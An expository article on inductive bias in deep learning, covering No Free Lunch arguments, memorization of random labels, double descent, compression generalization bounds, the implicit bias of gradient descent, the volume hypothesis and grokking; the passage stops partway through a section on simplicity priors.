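# Inductive bias in deep learning and what behaviour on unseen inputs shows about what a model has learned

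## What is inductive bias, and why does learning need it?

Inductive bias is whatever leads a learning system to generalize in one way when its training examples would have allowed another. A program that learns from examples trains on only some of the cases it will have to handle, and those examples alone do not determine what it should do with the rest. David Hume asked in the eighteenth century what justifies drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. Engineers have to answer a practical version of this question, because a program must output something even for inputs it was not trained on. In deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses large neural networks, nobody specifies most of the bias explicitly, so researchers have to infer it, largely by observing how networks behave on inputs unlike their training data.

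### Models, losses and data

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes an input, such as an image or a passage of text, and computes an output, such as a label or a probability for each possible next word. Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, write a network as g with a subscript θ, where θ stands for all the parameters. The network's architecture is the fixed part, which consists of the computations it performs and how they connect.

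Training means finding good values for θ. The designers choose a loss, a quantity that is small when the network's outputs on the training examples are close to the desired ones. With m examples, each an input x and a desired output y, a typical loss is an average:

L(θ) = (1/m) · [ ℓ(g(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + ℓ(g(xₘ; θ), yₘ) ]

Here ℓ is the penalty for a single answer. Gradient descent lowers the loss L in small steps. At each step it computes whether a slight increase in each parameter would raise or lower L, then shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it.

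Practitioners usually set aside a random part of their data as a test set, so the training and test examples come from the same source, the training distribution. A high test score therefore shows that the network has done more than store its examples, but not which rule it follows. As a toy example, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these data: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. The network did very well on test pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance once the shapes moved. It had learned to classify by location, which fit the training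 data as well as shape did.

Pictures with the shapes moved are out-of-distribution, meaning they differ systematically from what the training source produces. Implausible inputs are the extreme case. The source would almost never produce them, and they include random noise, a blank image or a meaningless string of characters. Networks still produce an output for such inputs. Geirhos and colleagues describe standard image classifiers that assign the label "guitar" with high certainty to certain abstract patterns and to many images that look like white noise to people.

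Developers usually train language models more than once. In pretraining, a network learns from a huge body of unlabelled text by doing a task whose answers are in the text, such as predicting the next word. Developers then adapt the network by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset) or by prompting it (putting instructions or examples in its input without changing its parameters).

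### Mitchell's definition

The standard definition comes from a 1980 report by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell on the need for biases in learning. Mitchell defined a bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", except "strict consistency with the instances". Gordon and Desjardins quoted the definition in 1995 in order to broaden it, and the review *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) still builds on it.

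Inductive bias is a learner's basis for choosing among rules that all get the training examples right. Dropping a rule because it gets an example wrong doesn't count as bias, since the data alone exclude that rule. "Bias" is not a criticism here. Mitchell concluded that a learner with no bias at all cannot do better than memorizing its examples.

Inductive bias can be described more mathematically as a prior, which is a weighting of the possible functions before any data arrive. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the prior as favouring particular functions "among the many that fit the data".

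### The No Free Lunch theorem

David Wolpert and others proved the first No Free Lunch theorems for learning in the 1990s. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a version whose proof needs only counting. If there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and the learner has seen the correct output for m < n of the inputs, then exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions agree with those examples. At any unseen input, each of the k outputs is correct under exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of those functions.

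The proof is by counting. A function of this kind is a table with n cells, each holding one of k values. The observations fill in m cells, and each of the other n − m cells can hold any of the k values, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ tables fit the observations. Fixing the value of one empty cell leaves n − m − 1 free cells and so kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ tables, whichever value is chosen. Each value therefore appears in that cell in 1/k of the tables that fit the observations. Whatever a learner that sees only the training data predicts for the new input, it will be right for 1/k of the functions consistent with that data.

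Ebtekar and colleagues work an example with the numbers 0 to 18 as both inputs and outputs. The learner observes that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11. What does 0 go to? There are 19¹⁶ functions that fit, about 288 quintillion, and 19¹⁵ of them support each possible answer. Almost anyone would guess f₁(x) = x, which gives 0. But consider

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

with the result reduced to its remainder on division by 19. At 4, 8 and 11 one of the brackets is zero, so f₂ agrees with f₁ there. At 0 the brackets multiply to −352, which leaves remainder 9. So f₂ fits the data perfectly and predicts 9.

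f₁ and f₂ each belong to a small family of formulas, so the advice to pick a small family doesn't settle which to prefer. f₁ is one of only 361 straight-line formulas on these 19 numbers, against 130,321 formulas of degree three or less. In learning theory, large families are risky because some member will fit almost any data by luck. (Multiplying the three brackets in f₂ by each constant from 0 to 18 gives 19 formulas that all fit the observations, one for every possible answer at 0.) Ebtekar and colleagues point out that fixing the leading terms as x³ − 4x² and leaving the rest free gives a family that contains f₂ and also has 361 members. That family looks rigged, and they did choose it after seeing the data. But a learner that starts with it will do well if f₂ is the true formula, and one that starts with straight lines will do badly.

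People expect straight lines because straight lines have served them well before, and evolution may have prepared them to. Such experience can sharpen a bias, but Ebtekar and colleagues show that the first bias has to come from somewhere else. Suppose a learner has solved many earlier problems and knows the complete correct function for each. If every possible function is given a number, the series of problems is itself a function, from a problem's position in the series to the number of its solution. The counting argument therefore applies unchanged, and after any run of solved problems, every candidate for the next solution is consistent with the same number of continuations. They add a toy model of evolution in which each creature computes one fixed function and survives a day only if it gives the right output for that day's input. If the first population contains all functions equally,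 the creatures that survive inputs 4, 8 and 11 on the first three days survive a new input on day four at a rate of one in nineteen, the same rate as without any selection.

A fair objection is that nobody believes all 288 quintillion functions are equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, argue that weighting all functions equally assumes in advance that seen cases carry no information about unseen ones, in which case no learner beats another. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, answers that the equal weighting is a mathematical tool and that he does not advocate it as a belief. He also points out that "the real world is not uniform" does not justify any particular algorithm, since the world could be non-uniform in a way that makes that algorithm perform worse. He gives the example of a scientist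 who always picks the method that did worst on held-out data. Across all possible target functions, this policy wins as often as picking the method that did best.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, take the practical line that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and that neural networks have biases which suit it. Ebtekar and colleagues do not dispute this, but they note that it is an argument from past success, which is what the version for learning to learn undercuts. (Their own way out is a bias towards short computer programs, known as Solomonoff induction.)

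The dispute about justification is still open, but learning needs a bias however it is resolved. Sterkenburg and Grünwald offer a weaker statement that does not use the equal weighting. For any rule that draws conclusions from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another such rule does well. This is enough to show that every such rule has a bias. Neural networks generalize, so they have one too, and experiments are needed to find out what it is.

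### Where a network's bias comes from

Geirhos and colleagues name four sources: architecture, training data, loss function and optimization.

Architecture is the most visible source of inductive bias. A convolution, the building block of many image networks, applies the same small filter at every position. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) explains that this builds in the assumption that a local pattern means the same thing wherever it occurs. A convolutional network could not have taken the location shortcut with the stars and moons. Choices that are much less visible also matter. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) describes networks trained on collages of two pictures, either of which was enough to predict the label. Changing only the activation function, the simple curve applied to a network's intermediate values, shifted which picture the network relied on.

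The optimizer adjusts the parameters, and gradient descent is the basic example. The loss of a neural network has many low points, and different optimizers can settle in different ones. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on handwritten digits, two classes at a time. Networks trained with Adam, a popular optimizer, forgot earlier digits much more sharply than networks trained with another, Shampoo, and lowering Adam's learning rate did not remove the difference. Researchers call an optimizer's preference for some solutions over others, when the loss does not specify that preference, its implicit bias. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) treats the architecture as fixing the set of available functions and the optimizer as selecting one of them. Pascanu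 and colleagues would call that division too simple, since the optimizer also limits which functions training can reach in practice. *Deep lifts* (2026) cites a substantial body of work that tries to separate the effects of the architecture from those of the optimizer.

Data belong on the list, even though Mitchell's definition excludes whatever the examples themselves force, because the same facts can be encoded in different ways. Teney and colleagues test networks on adding four-digit numbers, with the digits in either the usual or the reversed order. Networks learn the reversed version more easily because carrying starts from the units, which the reversed order puts first. Earlier training data can also shape how a network learns from later data, which is why pretraining matters.

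The last source of bias is the objective, the quantity that training minimizes or maximizes. Different objectives can reward correct answers on the same examples but lead training to different functions. According to Geirhos and colleagues, cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, tends to make a network stop learning once it has found one simple predictor, while a modified loss can lead it to use all the information available. Designers sometimes deliberately build a bias into the objective, for instance by penalizing outputs that violate a known physical equation.

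### Learning algorithms and trained models

Strictly, a bias belongs to a learning algorithm, which takes in a dataset and returns a function, such as a trained network. If a single network sorts stars from moons by location, that is a fact about that network. The claim that networks of this type tend to sort by location is about the algorithm, and supporting it takes repeated training runs with different random starting values for the parameters. On some of the tasks that Teney and colleagues used, standard networks differed enormously in accuracy from one random start to another, so a single run would have been a poor guide to what the algorithm tends to do.

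The distinction between a learner and the function it learns is less clear for pretrained models, which can be both. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) define a foundation model (a large pretrained model meant for many uses) as a learning algorithm. It takes a small dataset, through fine-tuning or in the prompt, and returns a function that makes predictions for new inputs. Its inductive bias is the set of functions it tends to return. Under this definition, everything that went into pretraining, including the data, counts as part of the learner.

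*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) tested which of two features GPT-3 models use when both predict the labels of the examples in the prompt equally well. The models strongly favoured the sentiment of a text over a superficial feature such as its punctuation. A learner with no earlier exposure to language would have no obvious reason to prefer sentiment.

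Measuring such a bias is easy to get wrong. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) gave language models up to 49 points from an unknown numerical function and asked for its value at a new point. It compared the models' answers with predictions that assumed either smooth or jagged functions, and the answers looked most probable under the jagged assumption. But that assumption spreads its probability more widely, so almost any answer looks more probable under it. The same test wrongly indicated that artificial learners built to expect smooth functions expected jagged ones. After a correction, the models' answers sometimes fitted smoother functions best, though they still pointed towards functions that vary over short distances. Fine-tuning on smooth functions shifted the models' bias towards smoothness.

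### Three meanings of "prefer"

When people say that a model "prefers" something, they can mean one of three things. The first is inductive bias, which is a learning algorithm's tendency to favour some functions over others that fit the training data equally well. The second is that a trained model gives some inputs higher scores than others, as when a generative model assigns one image a higher probability than another, or a classifier gives a higher probability that one picture contains a guitar than that another does. The third is that a trained model chooses some outputs over others, as when a chatbot recommends one restaurant and not the one next door.

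A model can give an input a high score without choosing it over another input. For example, a classifier may give a noise-like pattern a high score for "guitar", but it doesn't choose the pattern over a photograph of a guitar, because it outputs labels and doesn't pick images. One classifier's high score also doesn't establish that training tends to produce classifiers that do this, though it becomes good evidence if many separately trained networks do the same. A language model may say that one sentence is better than another when asked, yet assign the other sentence a higher probability as text.

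### What the loss leaves out

The sum in the formula for L(θ) includes only the training inputs, so two settings of the parameters that give the same outputs on those inputs have the same loss, even if one labels white noise "guitar" and the other labels it "teapot". Designers often add a penalty on large parameter values, which can change how the model labels noise, but the penalty has no term for what that label should be. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs and training rewards some of them, so the set of scored cases shifts as the model changes, but it still contains only cases that came up during training.

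Geirhos and colleagues advise against using white noise as a benchmark because there is no correct answer to grade against. That is sensible for a benchmark. The missing answer also makes it harder to interpret the network's response as evidence of what it has learned, but the network still responds, and something about how it was made must explain that response. The loss alone cannot explain it, since the same loss is compatible with every other response. Anyone who concludes from a strange output on a strange input that training rewarded this behaviour still has to rule out the architecture, the optimizer and the data.

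## Why do networks that could memorize their data generalize anyway?

A network with more parameters than training examples can usually fit those examples in many ways, some of which amount to memorizing. A function that memorizes labels every training image correctly but does no better than guessing on other images. Large image classifiers can compute such functions, yet they do well on test images. The explanation could lie in which functions a network can compute, in how strongly its architecture favours some of them over others, or in the optimizer.

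### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how much networks can memorize. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 for training, and replaced every training label with a random one, so there was no relation between pictures and labels to learn. They then trained ordinary networks with the same settings they had used for the true labels. They did the same with ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The results below are for convolutional networks of the Inception family, trained without any of the usual measures against overfitting.

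| Dataset | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

The CIFAR-10 network has 1,649,402 parameters, or about 33 for each training image. It memorized all 50,000 meaningless labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer. Networks also fit images made of random pixels. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fit all of them, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. So a network can learn a real pattern and memorize the exceptions in the same training run.

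These results undercut the standard explanation of generalization, which was that the class of available functions is too small to fit many examples by luck. One measure of a class's size is its Rademacher complexity, which is the average over random labels σ₁, …, σₙ (each +1 or −1) of the best match that any function h in the class achieves:

average of max over h of (1/n) · [σ₁h(x₁) + … + σₙh(xₙ)]

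A class of models that can fit any random labels has a Rademacher complexity of about 1, the maximum, which gives a limit on test error so loose that every classifier satisfies it. The older VC dimension (the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way) gives a limit that is too loose for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on n inputs of d numbers each.

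*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why generalization can't be put down to training reaching only a small part of the class. If this effective class were small, training error and test error would be close whatever the labels were. With random labels the test error has to be high, so the training error would have to be high too, but it was close to zero. The architecture, optimizer and settings were the same in the runs with real and random labels, so an explanation has to take the labels into account as well.

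Regularizers don't explain why these networks generalize either. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues got 89.05% test accuracy with two regularizers, random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights, and 85.75% with neither. Accuracy fell much more on ImageNet, from 77.84% to 59.80%, but random guessing would get only 0.1%.

### Double descent and soft preferences

Making a network larger can reduce its test error even when it is already big enough to fit its training data. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) plots test loss for ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100. As the layers get wider, the loss falls, rises and then falls again. The second fall begins around the width at which the network can fit its training data almost perfectly. The U-shaped curve in textbooks covers only the first fall and the rise, as a bigger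 model first captures more of the pattern and then starts to fit noise. Belkin and colleagues made the full pattern, called "double descent", well known in 2019, but Wilson traces it back at least to 1989.

Linear regression shows the same curve and makes the reason easier to see. Suppose there are n noisy examples and d adjustable coefficients. If d is smaller than n, the model cannot fit every example exactly. If d equals n, there is normally only one exact fit, and it reproduces all the noise, often with very large coefficients. Once d exceeds n, infinitely many settings fit exactly, and the learner's inductive bias determines which one it learns. Test error therefore peaks when d equals n, because there is no other exact fit for an inductive bias to favor.

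Wilson tracks the change with a quantity called effective dimensionality:

N_eff = λ₁/(λ₁ + α) + λ₂/(λ₂ + α) + …

Each λ measures how sharply the loss curves in one direction of parameter space, and α is a fixed constant. A sharply curved direction adds nearly 1 to the total and a flat one nearly 0, so N_eff roughly counts the directions in which the data constrain the parameters. As the ResNet's number of parameters grows, N_eff rises until the network can fit the training data and then falls.

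Wilson's explanation for both puzzles is a soft inductive bias, by which he means a very large class of functions combined with a preference for simpler ones. His main example is not a neural network at all. Take a polynomial of high degree, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + …, and minimize

misfit to the data + γ⁰w₀² + γ¹w₁² + γ²w₂² + …, with γ > 1

The penalty grows with the power of x, so the model uses high powers only when low ones cannot fit the data. If the points lie on a straight line, the fitted curve is close to a straight line. If they are pure noise, a polynomial of degree 150 can still pass through them. Zhang and colleagues observed the same behaviour in networks. Wilson also compared a penalized polynomial of degree 15 with an unpenalized one and with a quadratic, on three problems and many dataset sizes. The penalized version did at least as well as both throughout.

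The polynomial shows that a model can both fit noise and generalize well, and that this isn't unique to neural networks. But it works because Wilson picked a penalty that suits the curves he tested. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that a soft preference prevents overfitting only when it suits the problem, which is the No Free Lunch theorem again. The polynomial doesn't show whether neural networks have a suitable preference.

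### Compression bounds

One sign of a suitable preference would be that trained networks are simpler than they look. Wilson argues that a long-established type of theorem makes this precise. Choose a code for functions before seeing the training data, such that no codeword is the beginning of another, and let L(h) be the number of bits in the code for function h. If there are n independent training examples then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies

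true error(h) ≤ training error(h) + √( (L(h) · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

The proof uses the fact that, for a single function chosen in advance, the chance that training error understates true error by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²). It allows each function h a failure probability of δ · 2^(−L(h)). These probabilities add up to at most δ because no codeword is the start of another. Setting exp(−2nε²) equal to a function's allowed failure probability and solving for ε gives the square root above. PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea to a distribution over functions, and Wilson uses the name "PAC-Bayes" for both kinds of bound.

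The formula gives a tighter bound when the trained function has a shorter description. For CIFAR-10, with n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, storing all 1,649,402 parameters at 32 bits each gives a square root of about 19, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. If a 1,000-byte file could describe the same function, the square root would be 0.24. If the labels are random, there are 10^50,000 ways to label the images, and nearly all of them need at least about 166,000 bits in any code. The square root is then 1.07, which is again too large to guarantee anything, as it should be, because fitting random labels does not help a network predict new ones. Unlike Rademacher complexity, the bound depends on which function training found, so it can distinguish a network that learned from one that memorized. Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues used a bound of this kind in 2022 to guarantee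 an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

In practice, people produce the short file by quantization, rounding each parameter to one of a few values. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) then runs an ordinary file compressor on the result and uses the length of the output as L(h).

Language models need a different version, because successive tokens (words or pieces of words) are not independent and the loss on a single token has no upper limit. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, proved one:

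expected loss ≤ training loss + C · ln V + S · √C + √(2C) + quantization gap

V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, S measures how much the loss varies from token to token, and the last term is the loss added by rounding. The complexity C is roughly (N/D) · b · ln 2, for N parameters at b bits each and D training tokens. For a typical model, Finzi and colleagues take V = 50,000, three bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter. C is then about 1/9, and the four added terms total about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). Training loss is around 2 nats per token, and uniform guessing would give a loss of about 11.

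The guarantee is therefore a loss of at most 3.8 nats, equivalent to choosing evenly among 45 tokens, while the training loss is equivalent to choosing among about 7. That gap is much larger than the tiny ones people see between training and test loss, though 45 is still far below 50,000. The bound improved with model size across the Pythia family of open models, but Finzi and colleagues left out the largest, with 12 billion parameters, because it did not quantize properly. Strictly, the guarantee covers a rounded and slightly smoothed copy of the model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) makes the same point about an earlier bound for LLaMA 2, which applies to 2-bit copies, not the original.

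Rounding also produces a file that grows with the number of parameters, even if the network has learned very little. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, describe the training process instead. A "student" model generates candidate training texts from a shared random seed, and a "teacher" trained on real data picks which one the student trains on next. The code records only the picks, so it needs bits only where teacher and student disagree. Anyone with the code can repeat the training and recover the student. Models trained with the usual ratio of data to parameters needed about one bit per parameter, and fewer per parameter as they grew. At the same loss, larger models needed fewer bits in total than smaller ones. For models with billions of parameters, the resulting bound is tighter than 4-bit rounding would give even if the rounding did no damage.

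Simplicity therefore explains a good deal, but not everything. All these bounds concern new data from the same source as the training data, so they do not constrain what a network does with white noise or a meaningless string. They also show that a trained network that compresses well will generalize, but not why training found such a network. Finzi and colleagues concede that their argument from training curves "falls short of explaining why the complexity is low".

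### What gradient descent adds

The optimizer is an obvious candidate explanation, and *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) surveys a large literature that attributes generalization to it. In the simplest case, a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has one training example, with input x = (1, 2) and desired output y = 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit this example perfectly, including (1, 2) and (5, 0).

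Start from w = (0, 0) and use half the squared error as the loss. The gradient is the prediction error multiplied by the input, so each step is

new w = w − η · (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) · (1, 2)

where η is the step size. Every step is a multiple of (1, 2), so w never leaves the line through the origin and (1, 2). With η = 0.1 the weights go to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), and the error halves each time. The only point on that line that fits is (1, 2), and descent ends there.

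The solution (1, 2) is also the smallest. Every perfect fit has the form (1, 2) + t · (2, −1), and because the two vectors are at right angles, its squared length is 5 + 5t², which is smallest at t = 0. The weights (5, 0) correspond to t = 2 and have squared length 25. At the new input (1, 0), the smallest solution predicts 1 and the weights (5, 0) predict 5. Both solutions have zero loss, so the loss alone does not determine which one training finds.

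The solution also depends on where gradient descent starts. From (4, −2), it ends at (5, 0), because it can add only multiples of (1, 2) to the weights. Changing the optimizer changes the solution too. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. Here that makes the two steps equal, so from zero the weights move towards (5/3, 5/3), which also fits the data and predicts 5/3 at (1, 0).

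The argument holds for any number of examples. Gradient descent from zero can reach only weighted sums of the training inputs, and if the inputs are linearly independent, only one such sum fits all the data. Zhang and colleagues used this smallest-norm solution to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and got a test error of 1.2% from the raw pixels. A standard preprocessing step cut the error to 0.6% but raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390. So although a small norm can be used to choose among solutions for one set of features, it is a poor guide to which features generalize best.

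Classifiers behave differently because their loss never reaches zero. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) contrasts squared loss, which leads to small weights, with logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes), which leads to large margins. The margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training point. In 2018 Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent on logistic loss converges in direction to the linear classifier with the largest margin. The theorem requires a linear model, two classes that a flat boundary can separate perfectly, and small enough steps. The starting point doesn't matter here. Once every point is on the correct side, scaling up the weights always lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit. As they grow, the points nearest the boundary increasingly dominate the gradient, and those points determine the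 boundary with the largest margin. Convergence is very slow, with the distance from the final direction shrinking only like one over the logarithm of the number of steps.

### Do most fitting networks generalize already?

Some researchers think the optimizer contributes little to how well deep networks generalize. Under the volume hypothesis, most parameter settings that fit the training data also generalize, so almost any method of finding one would work. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) states the hypothesis as the claim that gradient descent is about as likely as a random choice among those settings to reach a solution with a given test loss.

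Chiang and colleagues tested this in 2023 with a method they called Guess and Check. They drew all of a network's weights at random, and redrew them until the network classified every training example correctly. Among networks with similar training loss (after adjusting for the size of the weights), the random ones did about as well on test data as those trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a few examples. Wilson cites this as evidence that the optimizer's bias is not needed.

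Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and traced the tie to a flaw in the setup. They trained 2,000 small convolutional networks to tell handwritten 0s from 7s using 16 examples. With starting weights between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had used, SGD averaged 83.6% on test images and random search 82.8%. With a standard choice of starting weights, SGD rose to 96.3% and random search did not change. Starting weights between −1 and 1 produce large outputs, which make the loss tiny as soon as every example is classified correctly, so SGD nearly stops. The scale doesn't affect random search, because multiplying a whole layer's weights by a positive number never changes which class scores highest in these networks. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by random search that already fit the training data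 perfectly, and SGD improved nearly all of them.

They then varied the size of the network. Wider networks did better under SGD but not under random search, so the gain from width came from the optimizer. Deeper networks did worse under random search and no better under SGD, which suggests that the effect of depth came from the architecture. Random search limited the experiments to two classes and at most 32 training examples, because a function that guesses at random fits 16 examples only once in 65,536 tries on average, and each further example doubles the number of tries needed.

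Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues prove in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) that if a small "teacher" network produced the labels, a random large network that fits them will typically generalize. The proof relies on counting the weight settings that make the large network compute the same function as the teacher. The teacher has w units in each layer, the large network has W units in each of D layers, and every weight takes one of q values, including zero. The large network matches the teacher if w units in each layer copy the teacher's units and every weight that carries another unit's output into those units or into the final output is zero. This fixes about w · W weights per layer. The rest can take any value, since they cannot affect the output. With W = 1,000 and w = 10, each layer has about 10,000 fixed weights and 990,000 free ones.

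At least about one in q^(wWD) random networks therefore computes the teacher's function exactly. Guess and Check needs at most roughly that many tries, so it behaves like a search through a class of that size, and its error is at most about (w · W · D · ln q)/n. A teacher with more units would need more fixed weights, which makes its function exponentially rarer among random networks. Choosing weights uniformly thus strongly favours functions that a small network can compute. Random labels have no small teacher, so the theorem gives no guarantee for them, which matches what Zhang and colleagues saw.

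The original theorem requires weights from a fixed list of values and, for deep networks, error-free labels. *Deep lifts* removes both restrictions. For continuous weights the bound gains a factor for the teacher's depth, and for m corrupted labels it gains a term proportional to m. Both results still assume that a small network can produce the uncorrupted labels, and neither compares random networks with trained ones. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison in a simplified setting where the network is a product of matrices. There, Guess and Check provably gets worse as the matrices get wider, until gradient descent beats it. Guess and Check gets better with depth, the opposite of what Peleg and Hein found in their small image classifiers.

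Guess and Check is too slow for larger datasets, so Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, replaced guessing with an algorithm from statistical physics. The algorithm takes a random walk through the weight settings and becomes less likely to return to combinations of training and test accuracy the more often it has visited them. The size of the correction needed to even out the visits shows how many settings have each combination. They applied the algorithm to networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, using images from all ten classes of MNIST and of Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). The table gives test accuracy for their basic network of about 76,000 weights. "Random" means the most common test accuracy among all settings that fit the training images.

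| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The gap narrows with more data, from 30 points to 13.5 on MNIST and from 27 to 9 on Fashion-MNIST. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture's bias dominates as data increase. They suggest this is why Peleg and Hein, who used at most 32 examples, found that SGD played a large role, while Yang and colleagues, who used much more data, found that typical networks that fit the training data often did as well as or better than those trained with SGD.

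The trend is less clear when measured by errors. On MNIST, the typical random network made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so the optimizer's advantage grew. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Still, the typical random network reached 75% accuracy on MNIST, where chance is 10%, so most of the accuracy above chance did not require gradient descent. With 600 images, gradient descent added 5 to 14 percentage points across all the networks that Pakman and colleagues tested. Nobody has made the same measurement on a large network with ordinary weights.

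### Grokking

In most of these experiments, training stops soon after the network fits its data. In 2022, Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported that if training continues, a network can begin to generalize long after that point, which they called grokking. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on tables of arithmetic such as division modulo 97, and held back some entries for testing. In one run, training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the held-back entries took close to a million steps to reach that level.

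In many of these experiments, weight decay keeps changing the parameters after the training answers are all correct, because it shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The example with x = (1, 2) and y = 5 shows how this works. The starting weights (5, 0) fit perfectly, so the error alone would not make gradient descent change them. Weight decay shrinks them a little, the prediction drops just below 5, and the next step corrects it by adding a small multiple of (1, 2) to the weights. Over many steps, the weights move along the line of near-perfect fits and settle just short of (1, 2). Training error stays close to zero throughout, but the prediction at (1, 0) falls from 5 to just under 1.

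Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside a small transformer that learns addition modulo 113. Its general solution represents numbers as positions on a circle and adds them by combining rotations. This solution developed gradually alongside the memorized answers, while test accuracy was still poor. Test accuracy improved suddenly when weight decay removed the memorized answers.

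Varma and colleagues (2023) explain why networks end up with the general solution. Memorizing requires larger weights with every extra training example, while a general rule requires weights of the same size however many examples there are. Memorizing should therefore require smaller weights than the general rule when the dataset is small enough. To test this, they took networks that had already grokked and trained them further on a smaller set of examples, and the networks went back to memorizing.

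Grokking can also occur without weight decay. Kumar and colleagues (2023) produced it with plain gradient descent in a two-layer network that learned a polynomial. They attribute the delay to the network first fitting its training data while its internal features barely change, and only later developing the features that generalize. A late jump in test accuracy therefore does not by itself show that a penalty on the weights caused it.

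## Do neural networks prefer simple functions, and simple in what sense?

A network computes some function even before training, when its parameters are random. If most random settings compute simple functions, training begins with a strong bias towards simplicity, which would help explain why trained networks compress so well. But "simple" can mean that a function has a short description, that its output changes slowly, that changing one input rarely changes its output, or that a small circuit can compute it. These properties often occur together, but some functions have one and lack another.

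### From parameters to functions

The parameter-function map takes each setting θ of a network's parameters to the function the network computes with that setting. Many settings lead to the same function, so choosing θ at random can produce some functions far more often than others. The prior P(f) is the probability that a network with randomly chosen θ computes the function f.

A single artificial neuron is enough to show the effect. Suppose it has one input x, which is 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if wx + b is positive and 0 otherwise. Draw w and b independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. The output at x = 0 depends on the sign of b, and the output at x = 1 on the sign of w + b. These signs differ only if w has the opposite sign to b and is larger in size, which happens a quarter of the time. So the neuron can compute all four possible functions, but the constant functions "always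 0" and "always 1" each have probability 3/8, while "copy x" and "reverse x" each have probability 1/8.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured the prior of a larger network. It had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, and one binary output. The inputs have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, so a function can be written as a list of 128 zeros and ones, one output for each combination. There are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) such lists.

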